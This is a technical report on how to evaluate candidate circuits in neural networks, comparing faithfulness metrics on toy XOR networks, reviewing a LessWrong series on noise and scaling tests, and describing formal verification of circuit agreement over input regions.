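The model and both circuits output 0 at the corner. Circuit A starts half a unit too high, but it responds to both inputs in the right proportion. Circuit B matches the model exactly at the corner, but it responds twice as strongly as it should to the first input and ignores the second. Ignoring an input is a serious fault in an explanation of a network that is supposed to compute XOR.

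| σ | Bit agreement, A | Bit agreement, B | Logit error, A | Logit error, B | Mean KL, A | Mean KL, B | Correlation, A | Correlation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.0064 | 0.0045 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.4% | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.0059 | 0.022 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 90.5% | 0.57 | 1.70 | 0.0046 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.71 |

Circuit A's logit is exactly five sixths of the model's, so the two always have the same sign. Circuit B outputs 1 when a exceeds 0.25, while the model outputs 1 when a + b exceeds 0.5. At σ = 0.05 both events are so rare that Circuit B's output bit matches the model's 100% of the time, the same as Circuit A's.

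At σ = 0.05, B, the circuit that ignores an input, has a smaller logit error than A. A's error is mostly the offset it already has at the corner, while B's comes entirely from its wrong slope and is zero without noise. The growth formula of the previous section gives mean squared errors of 0.25 + 2σ² for A and 72σ² for B. They are equal at σ ≈ 0.06, and above that level A has the smaller error. An experimenter who tested only σ = 0.05 would therefore rank the two circuits in the opposite order from one who tested only σ = 0.1.

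With KL, the switch happens at almost the same point, just below 0.06. But A's mean KL falls as the noise grows, while its logit error rises. A's logit error is always a sixth of the model's logit, so it shrinks when noise pushes the logit towards zero. When noise pushes the logit further down, the error grows, but the model's and A's probabilities are both close to zero, so KL stays small.

The maximum error depends on the size of the region in the same way. Within a distance r of the corner, this error is 0.5 + 1.41r for A and 8.49r for B, so B is better up to r ≈ 0.07 and worse beyond that.

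Only the correlation favours A at every noise level. It needs to be reported with the slope, but the slope alone would misleadingly favour B, because it is 0.83 for A and exactly 1 for B. On average B moves as far as the model does, but half of the variance in B's movement is unrelated to the model's movement.

The dead circuit, which always outputs −3, has exactly the same logit error as B at every noise level. Its bit agreement is higher, at 96.1% against 90.5% for σ = 0.2, because the model rarely outputs 1 near this corner and the dead circuit never does. Someone using only these two measures would therefore discard B in favour of a circuit that ignores its input. Correlation distinguishes the two circuits, since it is 0.71 for B and undefined for a constant output.

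The correlation has to be computed separately at each anchor. Suppose the model and circuit B both have logits of −3 at two corners and +3 at the other two, and respond to noise at every corner as they do at (0,0). Pooling the four corners at σ = 0.1 then raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.96, only because the model and B both give the two pairs of corners logits of opposite sign. A search that accepts only circuits with the right bits already guarantees this agreement in sign.

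A and B can also tie on the bits by chance. At σ = 0.1, B disagrees with the model on 0.6% of draws, so an experimenter who takes 200 draws has a 29% chance of seeing no disagreement and reporting that A and B are equally good. With 1,000 draws, that chance is about 0.2%. The logit errors of 0.52 and 0.85 are easy to tell apart with 200 draws because every draw contributes to them.

### Scaled and shifted circuits

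In the example above, bit agreement may fail to distinguish the circuits, but it never contradicts the other measures. Bits and logits can also give opposite rankings. This happens at every noise level when one circuit outputs three times the model's logit and another outputs the model's logit plus 0.5.

The scaled circuit's output bit always matches the model's, because multiplying the logit by three preserves its sign. The shifted circuit's bit differs whenever the model's logit lies between −0.5 and 0, which happens near the corner (0,0) on 0.14% of draws at σ = 0.1 and on 3.2% at σ = 0.2. The shifted circuit's logit error is always 0.5, while the scaled circuit's is 6.2 at σ = 0.1 and 6.9 at σ = 0.2. Both circuits' logits have a correlation of 1 with the model's, so correlation doesn't distinguish them, but the slope does (3 for the scaled circuit and 1 for the shifted one).

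The scaled circuit is the better explanation of which bit the model outputs, and its large logit error is irrelevant to that claim. But it explains poorly how sure the model is. At the clean corner, the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 21 to outputting a 1, compared with 1 in 13 for the shifted circuit and 1 in 8,100 for the scaled circuit. The KL divergence at that point is 0.0066 for the shifted circuit and 0.24 for the scaled one.

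A claim about decisions also depends on the decision threshold, because perfect bit agreement at one threshold does not guarantee it at another. Suppose the network's user treats an input as a possible 1 whenever the probability exceeds 5%. At σ = 0.1, the scaled circuit would then decide wrongly on 47% of draws near (0,0), and the shifted circuit on 23%.

Raw KL values are hard to judge, so some researchers rescale them. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2, scores a circuit by

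f = 1 − KL/KL_cut,

where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one 0. In a noise test this scale can be treacherous. If the empty XOR network outputs a logit of 0, the shifted and scaled circuits score 0.99 and 0.53 at the clean corner. If it outputs −2, which is closer to the model's −3, the same two circuits score 0.79 and −6.6. Since the empty network usually lies closer to the model at some corners than at others, rescaled scores from different anchors are not comparable unless the raw values accompany them.

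### Top tokens and whole distributions

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and people often reduce this to the most probable token, much like reducing a logit to a bit. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "Sara" at 40%, "Lisa" at 39% and other words at 21%. One circuit gives 39%, 40% and 21%, and another gives 90%, 5% and 5%. The first has the wrong top token but a KL of 0.00025, while the second has the right top token but a KL of 0.78, about 3,000 times as large. The second circuit would score higher on top-token agreement, although it doesn't reproduce the model's near tie between the two names.

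Researchers disagree about which comparison to use for circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) says that some prefer KL because it covers the whole vocabulary, while others prefer task accuracy because KL gives weight to tokens unrelated to the task. It reports both. *MIB* says that no metric is perfect and that the metric partly defines the task. This seems right, because choosing the name and producing the model's next-token distribution after a sentence are different tasks, and a circuit for one is not necessarily a circuit for the other.

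Geng and colleagues measured how often the two comparisons conflict in real circuits. They again compared circuits of equal size, this time using circuits found by four automatic search methods. With replacement activations from other prompts, the circuit with the better KL gave the worse answers on unseen prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

Those percentages probably overstate the conflict. In the reversed pairs, the answers of the circuit with the better KL scored only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points lower on average, or about one or two of the 100 test prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute many reversals to the replaced activations rather than to the metric. When they put some of the model's own activations back, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared. Replacing KL with a different score would not have helped much. Across all four methods combined, KL reversed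 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the probability difference 17.6%.

Compressed models, which like circuits are altered copies of a full model, give a cleaner measurement of the gap. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) made 802 such copies of 19 open models by rounding weights, deleting weights or layers, and adding noise. She ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted the positions where the top token changed. She compared this flip rate with KL and with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL was a worse guide to the flip rate. When two copies came from different models and texts and their flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with the smaller KL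 had the higher flip rate in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for the copy with the smaller total variation.

If every logit moves by a small amount of order ε, the gap between the top two tokens and the total variation also change by order ε, but KL grows like ε² because it has its minimum at zero difference. The rate of top-token flips therefore scales with the square root of KL. However, the reported KL is an average over tokens, and a few tokens with a large divergence distort the square root of that average. In noise tests, the quadratic growth also makes a circuit's KL look flat at small σ, even though the error in the logits is already rising in proportion to σ.

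Felicio also found that for one model on one body of text, flips closely follow the square root of KL whatever the type of compression. This is encouraging for a test that compares circuits of a single model on fixed inputs, but the result relies on the changes lowering the leading token's margin about as often as raising it, and circuits need not behave like that. For example, the scaled XOR circuit has a total variation of about 0.05 at the clean corner but no flips. Deleting whole layers, the compression method most like isolating a circuit, was also the only one that deviated significantly from the common curve.

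Let μ be the margin in probability between the model's top token and the runner-up on a single input. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on skipping part of a language model's attention computation, proves that the top token stays the same if KL is below μ²/2. For a margin of 0.5, this limit is 0.125. In the "Sara" example, the margin is 0.01 and the limit is 0.00005, and the first circuit's KL exceeds it. A small mean KL gives no such guarantee, because a few inputs can still have a large KL or a tiny margin. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) therefore reports top-token agreement and the upper tail of KL separately from the mean.

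High overall agreement can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested four circuits for indirect-object identification in GPT-2, scoring prompts the model answers correctly separately from those it gets wrong. With averages as replacement activations, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The model errs on fewer than 1% of these prompts, so the best-known circuit still agrees with it on about 98.8% of all prompts despite reproducing only 15.2% of its errors. Searching for circuits that minimise KL from the model's full distribution did not solve the problem. The three circuits found this way include both the best and the worst of the four at reproducing errors.

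Part of this gap arises because models tend to make mistakes where the top two answers are close, so a small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared correctly and wrongly answered prompts with equal margins, several gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank, but a gap remained for every tested circuit for indirect-object identification. They then added attention heads at particular positions to the best-known circuit, which raised its error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. A constant shift towards the wrong name that caused the same drop raised error agreement to only 20.4%. The omitted heads thus supplied something that varies from prompt to prompt, unlike the offset in the shifted XOR circuit.

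Research on compressed models points to another limitation of KL. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), who work at a company that publishes compressed models, tested 28 compressed versions of one language model and 41 of another. Among versions close to the original, KL was unrelated to benchmark scores for the first model and not significantly related for the second. It tracked how often a version and the original differed in getting a question right, but not whether the change was an improvement. This is a serious defect when choosing a model to use, but mostly harmless when testing an explanation, because the explanation is supposed to match the model's behavior, whether or not the model is right.

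### When an exact test is too strict

Requiring an exact match can reject a good circuit, which is the opposite of the fault in coarse measures. Jha (2026) describes this problem in *Noise-Tolerant Verification of Compositional Boolean Recovery*, which studies networks trained on rules such as parity. Parity extends XOR to many bits and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A natural exact test writes the network's truth table in algebraic normal form and checks whether the resulting formula equals the one for the rule. Algebraic normal form is the unique way of writing a Boolean function as an XOR of terms, where each term is the constant 1, one input or an AND of several inputs.

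A small error can change this formula drastically. The formula for the parity of ten bits has ten terms, x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x₁₀. Suppose a network gets only one of the 1,024 inputs wrong, the one where all bits are 0. Its formula is the parity formula XORed with (1 ⊕ x₁)(1 ⊕ x₂)…(1 ⊕ x₁₀), which multiplies out to all 1,024 possible terms. The ten original terms cancel and 1,014 remain, so the network's formula shares no terms with the parity formula, even though the network is right on 99.9% of inputs. In Jha's example, a network a few hundred bit flips away from parity has a formula with 24,998 terms.

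Accuracy alone fails in the other direction, because a shortcut can give the right answers on easy inputs without computing the rule. Jha proposes two checks that allow for some errors. One comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Two different Boolean functions of n bits whose terms combine at most k bits differ on at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs. A network that differs from such a function on fewer than half that many inputs is therefore closer to it than to any other function of that kind. For the parity of ten bits, k = 1, and the network may be wrong on up to 255 of the 1,024 inputs. For two-bit XOR, the same calculation allows no errors on the four clean inputs.

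The other check compares the Walsh spectra of the network and the rule, which list how strongly each function correlates with the parity of every subset of the inputs. With outputs of +1 and −1, each disagreement adds (±2)² = 4 to the squared difference, so the mean squared distance is 4δ, where δ is the share of wrong bits. The squared distance between the spectra is also 4δ. Among a small set of plausible candidate rules, the checks ranked the right one first in 23 of 25 cases. In the other two, the network had failed to learn the output bit.

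These checks compare a network with the ideal rule, choose from a list that someone has to supply, and cover only inputs made of 0s and 1s. But the same underlying problem arises in a noise test. Requiring identical logits would reject circuit A, which makes every decision as the model does, for the same reason as circuit B. A test of logits needs a tolerance, which should be based on how far off the circuit can be before the explanation stops being useful for the claim being made.

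### A rule for choosing and reporting

The experimenter should write down the claim before looking at any scores, and then pick a measure that would get worse if the claim were false.

| Claim about the circuit | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the model's decisions | Bit or top-token agreement, separately for inputs the model gets right and wrong | The threshold, the number of draws and the score of a constant output |
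| It is as confident as the model | KL, or total variation | The upper tail as well as the mean, and which distribution comes first in KL |
| It gives the model's logit | Logit error | The tolerance and the error at the clean anchor |
| It responds to the same changes in the input | Correlation and slope at each anchor | How much the model's own logit moves |
| It is never off by more than a tolerance | Maximum error | The region, and whether the value comes from sampling or proof |

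A second measure takes almost no extra compute, because the logits have already been computed, and it often shows what the main measure misses. If the two measures rank the circuits differently, the report should include both rankings and the noise level at which the order changes. If the measure used to break a tie is chosen after seeing the results, a favoured circuit is more likely to come out ahead, because it only has to score best on one of several measures.

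Adding the same constant to every token's logit in a language model leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit error should use differences between tokens instead of raw logits. Many researchers compute KL over only part of the vocabulary. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses the top 100 logits, and Felicio uses the 64 likeliest tokens plus one entry for everything else, which made a median difference of 0.3% for her models. Rounding can also produce exact ties for the top token, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule then decides whether circuit and model agree. In the 16-bit format that Felicio used, between 0.15% and 6.2% of positions had such a tie.

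## A worked case: two circuits in a network trained on XOR

"Which Circuit is it?" is a 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The researchers, working with a group called Groundless, trained small networks on logic gates and tried several ways of identifying the right circuit. Their second post covers the tests that use only inputs and outputs, including the noise test. They chose tiny networks because they could list every circuit in them, and because a method that fails on tiny networks can hardly be trusted on a large language model.

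### The network and its candidates

The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of tanh units and one logit. The team trained it with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives the correct bit a higher probability. This puts the decision boundary at a logit of zero, and the loss keeps falling as logits move further from zero, even when every bit is already right. Méloux and colleagues trained their XOR networks with squared error, which puts the boundary at 0.5 and tends to keep activations between 0 and 1. Logit errors from the two projects are therefore not comparable.

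After training, the team ran each circuit alone on the four corners and kept those that gave the right bit every time. Many did, as in Méloux and colleagues' work. Several of the surviving node masks were not contained in one another, and a single node mask often had several edge masks that worked, some with the same number of connections, so choosing the smallest circuit would not have identified a single circuit. To keep the comparison manageable, the team took only the most complete edge mask for each node mask. Below, #34 is the circuit that keeps the units in node mask 34 and the fullest set of connections among them.

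The second post gives each hidden layer two units, but that size cannot be right for the circuits it describes. With one unit left in each layer, the logit can only rise, or only fall, as the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ increases. The sums at (0,1) and (1,0) add up to the same total as those at (0,0) and (1,1), so no threshold separates the first pair from the second. To compute XOR, a circuit smaller than the full model would therefore have to drop exactly one of the four hidden units.

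Removing any remaining connection from such a circuit also stops it from computing XOR. Most cuts leave a single chain of units, a constant output or a circuit that ignores an input. The other cuts leave two first-layer units, one of which has lost an input, say x₂. Then x₂ affects the logit only through the other unit, so raising x₂ always pushes the logit in the same direction. For XOR, raising x₂ must push the logit up when x₁ is 0 and down when x₁ is 1.

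So a network with two units per layer would allow only one working edge mask for each of these node masks, but the team found several. The team's node mask numbers also go up to at least 47, while four hidden units allow only 16 node masks. The network probably had three units per layer, the width that the post uses to illustrate an exhaustive search. That width gives 49 node masks that keep at least one unit in each layer. The rankings below don't depend on the width, but anyone who repeats the experiment will need to know it.

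### Two circuits that noise leaves close together

The team trained their main model on the four corners with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 added. When they tested the circuits on noisy inputs, every circuit began to disagree with the model. The best two, #34 and #44, stayed close to each other, and their logits differed from the model's but followed roughly the same shape.

In the plots, #44 seems to track the model's logit more closely than #34 does near the corner (0,0), but #34 has the higher bit agreement. The post gives no bit agreement scores, number of draws or error bars, so the size of the difference is unknown.

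The two findings are compatible. A plot of logits around (0,0) mostly shows inputs where the model's logit is well below zero, but bit agreement depends only on the few noisy inputs that fall between the model's decision boundary and the circuit's.

Small differences in the boundary also take many draws to detect. Suppose the model switches its output where x₁ crosses 0.5, one circuit switches at 0.45 and another at 0.44, and all three are otherwise alike. From a corner where x₁ = 0, the first circuit disagrees with the model when the noise in x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.5. At σ = 0.2 the probability of this is

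Φ(−2.25) − Φ(−2.5) ≈ 0.60%.

For the second circuit it is 0.77%. With separate draws, each circuit needs about 19,000 before the gap is twice its standard error. With shared draws, only those between 0.44 and 0.45 distinguish the circuits. About 3,600 shared draws produce six of these on average, just enough for a significant result. If #34 and #44 differ by this little, either could easily lead by chance.

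There is also a selection effect, because the team looked at the two best circuits in a ranking of many, and the top two in any long ranking tend to be close. Their near tie is therefore weak evidence that noise cannot separate circuits in general. But the team had hoped that noise would single out one circuit, and in this case it did not.

The XOR truth table gives the right output for each input but does not identify the circuit that the trained network uses, so it does not help to break the tie between #34 and #44. We can say that #34 is better only by naming a test on which it does better, and the series later does this with tests that change activations inside the network.

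### Scaling the inputs

The team next moved much further from the corners by multiplying the inputs, turning (0,1) into (0,10), for example. The ideal rule still gives 1 there, because 10 is above ½. A circuit that computes what the model computes should keep agreeing with the model far from the training data, while one that only gives the right answers at the corners may not. This test did not clearly separate #34 and #44 either.

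Multiplying the inputs is a weaker test than the distance they move suggests. It leaves (0,0) unchanged, which is the corner where the two circuits looked most different. The other three corners move outwards along straight lines, and the activations of tanh units soon level off along them. A tanh unit with weight 0.5 on x₂ and no bias has an activation of 0.46 at (0,1) and 0.9999 at (0,10), so moving on to (0,100) would change almost nothing. The test therefore adds little more than three output bits per circuit, and two circuits that get all three right are tied again.

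The team argues from these results that widening the inputs can never settle the question, because two circuits might always differ on a larger domain. That is true of functions in general but too pessimistic for this network. Far from the origin, a first-layer tanh unit is close to +1 or −1, depending on the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, except in a strip along the line where this sum is zero. With three such units, the lines divide the plane into at most six sectors. Far out in each sector, the model's logit is nearly constant, and so is the logit of any circuit that keeps the same input weights. Six inputs, one per sector, are therefore enough to compare the model with such a circuit everywhere far from the origin, apart from the strips. Scaling the corners covers at most three of these sectors.

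But a complete check of this kind might still fail to decide between two explanations. In an online discussion of replacement models, Lange gives the example of two models that both multiply arbitrary numbers perfectly. One might add x to itself y times, while the other uses the method taught in school. They give the same outputs on every input, so no choice of inputs can distinguish them.

### The model trained almost without noise

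The team then repeated both tests on a second model, trained with noise of only σ = 0.001 so that its training inputs were almost exactly at the corners. The circuits now differed more on some scores, but neither was better on both tests, since #44 was more robust to noise and #47 did better on inputs far from the corners.

A mask number refers to the same unit positions in both models, but retraining changes the weights, so #44 in the second model is a different function from #44 in the first. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so the unit that does a certain job in one trained model may be in a different position in another. The results therefore don't show that #44 became better or worse when the team removed the noise.

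Plots of the decision boundaries suggest why the rankings conflict. In the model trained with noise, the boundaries of the model and its two best circuits are fairly close to the ideal rule's, even away from the corners. In the model trained without noise, the two best circuits have very different boundaries, although they agree at all four corners. The noise test depends on where the boundaries are near the corners, and the scaling test depends on the far sectors. Training on only the exact corners does not constrain the boundaries in either place, so a circuit that matches the model in one may not match it in the other.

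Some circuits also did better on the task than the model when the inputs were noisy. The two invented functions from the start of this report show how this can happen if they swap roles. The model now outputs 1 when |x₁ − x₂| exceeds ½, so its boundary is two parallel diagonals, and the circuit has the ideal rule's cross. Both are right at every corner. At σ = 0.2, averaged over the corners, the model gives the wrong bit for about 5.5% of noisy inputs, while the circuit is always right. The noise test counts all of the model's errors against the circuit.

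This also happens in language models. Miller and colleagues tested the edge-level version of the indirect-object circuit. Its logit difference averaged close to 150% of the full model's, so they judged it much less faithful than the node-level version.

### What training noise adds

The team's explanation for the difference between the two models is that training noise shows the network more of the ideal rule. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the four corners are equally likely, and each noisy input keeps the label of the corner it came from. Given a noisy coordinate xᵢ, the probability that the clean bit was 1 minus the probability that it was 0 is

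tᵢ = tanh((2xᵢ − 1)/(4σ²)).

XOR is 1 when the two clean bits differ, which has probability

P(1) = (1 − t₁t₂)/2.

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs this probability. The probability exceeds ½ when t₁ and t₂ have opposite signs, that is, when one coordinate is above ½ and the other is below. The best possible network therefore has the cross as its boundary, the same boundary as the ideal rule, even though some of its training labels differ from the ideal rule's. If the ideal rule labels the noisy inputs directly, the target boundary is the cross by definition.

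The formula holds for any σ, but a network can learn the boundary only from inputs that land near it. At σ = 0.2, about 4.2% of the training inputs lie within 0.1 of one of the two lines. At σ = 0.001, the lines are 500 standard deviations from every corner, so no training input comes close. The cross and the pair of diagonals then have practically the same training loss. The initial weights and the path of the optimiser determine which of these boundaries, or which other one, the network learns.

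Training with noise also gives the logits a finite optimal size. At a clean corner with σ = 0.2, the best logit is about 11.8 in absolute value, because there is a small chance that the input came from a neighbouring corner. Without noise, the loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so their final size depends mostly on when training stops. The penalty on steep slopes that Bishop derived for training with noise is proportional to σ², so it is 40,000 times weaker at σ = 0.001 than at σ = 0.2.

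The team points out that training with noise makes the model fit the task more closely, but does not directly make any circuit fit the model. In the full model, other paths may compensate for a circuit's errors, but the circuit alone lacks those paths. Training with noise may also change which units the network relies on, so circuits from models trained with and without noise may not do comparable jobs.

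Méloux and colleagues measured one such change in an appendix to their work on XOR. Adding noise in training reduced the number of perfect circuits but raised the number of ways to read their units as logic gates. The noise therefore reduced the ambiguity about where the computation happens but increased the ambiguity about what it is. One possible reason for the drop in circuits is that the network needs more of its parts to hold the boundary in place, so fewer are spare. The LessWrong team did not study logic-gate readings, so their experiment cannot show whether noise also increases their number with cross-entropy.

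### Does a more accurate model make the test more reliable?

The team hypothesizes from the comparison that output-only tests of circuits are as reliable as the full model's fit to the ideal rule, though they call this suggestive rather than conclusive. Their results support the hypothesis if "reliable" means that agreement near the corners predicts agreement further out, because the circuits of the better-fitting model extrapolated better. But the results don't support it if "reliable" means that a test picks out one circuit, because the better-fitting model produced the closest tie.

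For output bits, one can work out how much the model's fit matters. Over any set of noisy inputs, let e_M be the share on which the model differs from the ideal rule, e_C the share on which the circuit does, and e_both the share on which both do. Where both are wrong they give the same bit, since there are only two. Hence

disagreement between circuit and model = e_M + e_C − 2e_both.

The overlap e_both lies between zero and the smaller of the two error rates, as long as the rates add up to less than 100%. This gives the following ranges for a circuit that is wrong on 3% of inputs.

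| Model differs from the ideal rule | Circuit differs from the ideal rule | Circuit differs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 5.5% | 3% | 2.5% to 8.5% |

The hypothesis is partly right, because a circuit that does the task well must also agree with the model if the model fits the ideal rule well. But if the fit is poor, two circuits with the same accuracy on the task can differ widely in how well they match the model.

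If the model makes no mistakes, its agreement with a circuit is the circuit's accuracy on the task, so any good solution to XOR would pass. A model's mistakes are useful because a circuit is unlikely to reproduce them by accident. A closer fit to the ideal rule therefore makes the test more consistent but less able to identify the computation that this particular network performs. The near tie between #34 and #44 in the better-fitting model is what we would expect.

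The formula does not support the stronger claim that a poor fit makes the test unreliable. A circuit whose logit is always half the model's agrees with the model on every bit, however badly the model does at XOR. The test never uses the ideal rule, so the model's fit can affect the result only indirectly.

Whether the noise and scaling tests rank circuits consistently may well depend on whether training constrained the model's outputs away from the corners, rather than on whether those outputs are correct. The two training runs cannot separate these explanations, because training with noise both constrained the outputs there and made them correct. A third run could separate them by adding noise of σ = 0.2 but labeling each noisy input by the diagonal rule, which gives a 1 when |x₁ − x₂| exceeds ½. A model that learned this rule would still be right at all four corners, but it would be wrong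 about XOR on about 5.5% of noisy inputs. If the two tests ranked its circuits consistently, the team's hypothesis would need to be reworded to refer to constraint rather than correctness.

A language model usually has no ideal rule to compare it with, and researchers know much less about the inputs on which training did not determine its behaviour. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes a similar risk for models that replace part of a network's computation. The replacement can have low error on familiar data while using a different mechanism, and may then behave differently from the original on unfamiliar data. The circuits of the XOR model trained without noise are a small example of this.

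### How much weight the experiment can bear

The team also trained networks on other gates, including AND and OR, but the noise and scaling results are only for XOR, and it is unclear whether they would hold for the other gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that task complexity strongly predicts how many equivalent circuits a small network has. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with increasingly redundant circuits around it. Noise might therefore leave even more circuits tied for a gate such as AND, but the ties might matter less because the circuits would share a pathway.

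The comparison also rests on one reported model for each noise level. Networks trained the same way from different initial weights can learn different boundaries, especially when the training data are only the corners, without noise. The reversal between #44 and #47 might be typical of such networks or peculiar to this one. A single model of each kind is not enough to determine how much of the difference between them comes from the noise.

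Taking one edge mask per node mask leaves out most of the candidates. The most complete edge mask is a reasonable choice because it usually removes the least from the model, but a sparser version of another node mask could have scored better. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the series, returns to the edge masks of #34 and finds that all the best ones score the same, even on tests that exchange activations between inputs. So even if #34 is the right set of units, the series does not establish which connections among them belong in the explanation.

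Several of the rankings are hard to check because readers have to take them from plots or from a sentence of text. An ordinary computer could easily produce better numbers, since testing 49 node masks at four corners and five noise levels, with 10,000 shared draws each, takes about ten million runs of a tiny network. Repeating these runs for a few dozen trained models at each of several levels of training noise would show how often the noise and scaling tests reverse each other's rankings, and whether reversals become rarer as the model's error e_M falls.

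## Replacing samples with guarantees over a region

The circuit and the model may still disagree on inputs between the sampled ones, however many noisy inputs an experimenter draws. This is easy to rule out for the XOR network, because its inputs have only two coordinates. Suppose the difference between the circuit's logit and the model's has a Lipschitz constant of 10 on a square of side 1 around a corner. A grid with spacing 0.01 covers the square with 10,201 points, and every point in the square lies within 0.0071 of a grid point. The largest difference anywhere in the square is therefore at most 0.071 above the largest difference on the grid. Such a grid is infeasible for an image with 784 pixels, since even two values per pixel give about 10²³⁶ grid points.

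Even many random draws can fall far short of the worst case. In the earlier example of a linear difference around such an image, the largest change in a million random draws is only about a sixth of the change from a step of the same length along the gradient, and the chance that a single draw matches that step is about 1 in 10¹⁷². *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than worst-case noise, by a factor proportional to the square root of the input's dimension. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved, and to noise that mixes the two kinds, where an adversary picks the worst direction within a random subspace. In the linear example, an adversary confined to 49 random dimensions out of 784 can produce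 a quarter of the full worst-case change.

Random draws can bound a percentile of the error but not its maximum. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculate that the largest error in 59 draws is above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, and that bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 draws. They also ran the published circuit for indirect-object identification on a million pairs, each made up of a prompt and a donor prompt that supplied the replacement activations. The mean KL from the model was 5.15, the 99.99th percentile was 12.25 and the largest value was 14.64. The KL thus still varied considerably among the worst hundred pairs, and another million pairs might well include a worse one.

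### Agreement at every point

Hadad and colleagues replace the draws with a proof. They call a circuit input-robust if

|c(z) − m(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region Z,

where m(z) is the model's output, c(z) is the circuit's output with everything outside it fixed at stated ablation values, and δ is the tolerance. With several outputs, a norm of the difference takes the place of the absolute value. The region usually consists of a small neighbourhood around each of several anchor inputs. In their experiments each neighbourhood is a box in which every pixel can move up or down by at most r, independently of the others. As with any claim of faithfulness, the result holds only for the stated region, tolerance and ablation values.

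The XOR circuit that omits the path ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) shows how such a guarantee differs from a noise test. If each input can move by up to r from the corner (1, 1), x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 + 2r, so the omitted path contributes nothing up to r = 0.5 and at most 2r − 1 beyond that. With a tolerance of δ = 0.1, the circuit is input-robust up to r = 0.55, and for any larger r the input (1 + r, 1 + r) is a counterexample. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 around the same corner activates the path in 0.02% of draws.

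### What the verifier proves

Software for verifying neural networks takes one network, a region of inputs and a forbidden condition on the outputs, and checks whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. Certified agreement involves two networks, so Hadad and colleagues join them into one. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full model, feed the same input to both, and fix the parts missing from the copy at the ablation values. The joint network outputs both sets of logits, and the forbidden condition is a gap between them larger than δ. If the verifier shows that no input in the region meets this condition, the circuit is input-robust.

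The verifier also has to account for the two halves sharing an input. If it bounded each half's logit separately between −3 and 3, it could prove only that the logits differ by at most 6, even if the circuit were an exact copy of the model.

In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern of all units is fixed, the gap is a linear function of the input, say d₀ + g·(z − x) around an anchor x. Its largest value in the box is

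d₀ + r(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|),

because the worst input moves every pixel by the full r in whichever direction increases the gap. (The smallest value has a minus sign instead, and one has to check both.) An exact verifier could in principle go through all patterns, ignoring inputs that don't produce the pattern in question. But every unit doubles the number of patterns, and even 24 units allow 17 million. Verifiers therefore bound the gap for many patterns at once. If the bound is too loose to decide the question, they split the problem into the case where a certain unit is on and the case where it is off, and try again.

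Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and allowed 45 seconds of splitting per query. A query can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer, and no answer doesn't mean that the circuit fails. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to prove that small changes to a tiny transformer's last internal activations don't alter its circuits' decisions. After retraining, the verifier gave no answer for half of each task's 128 inputs, although no counterexample turned up. The obstacle was a piecewise-linear normalisation step, where a change could cross from one linear piece to another. A model trained without this step passed for every input.

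Tanh units, like those in the LessWrong team's XOR network, have no linear pieces. A verifier has to enclose their curves between straight lines, which gives valid but approximate bounds. The grid is therefore probably simpler for a network with two inputs.

### Removing parts while the proof holds

The same check can guide the search for a circuit. Hadad and colleagues start with the whole model as the circuit, which agrees with itself everywhere. They go through the components from the last layer to the first, provisionally removing each one and running the verifier. If the verifier proves that the smaller circuit is still input-robust, they leave the component out. Otherwise, they put it back. Every circuit they keep, including the final one, is therefore proven to be input-robust.

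A component has to stay if its query runs out of time, so a certified circuit can contain parts that the model doesn't need near the anchors. The result also depends on the order of removal, and one pass doesn't always find a small circuit. In the six-component example that computes x₂, the first three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. Removing any one of them changes the XOR of the three, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore end with both copies still in the circuit.

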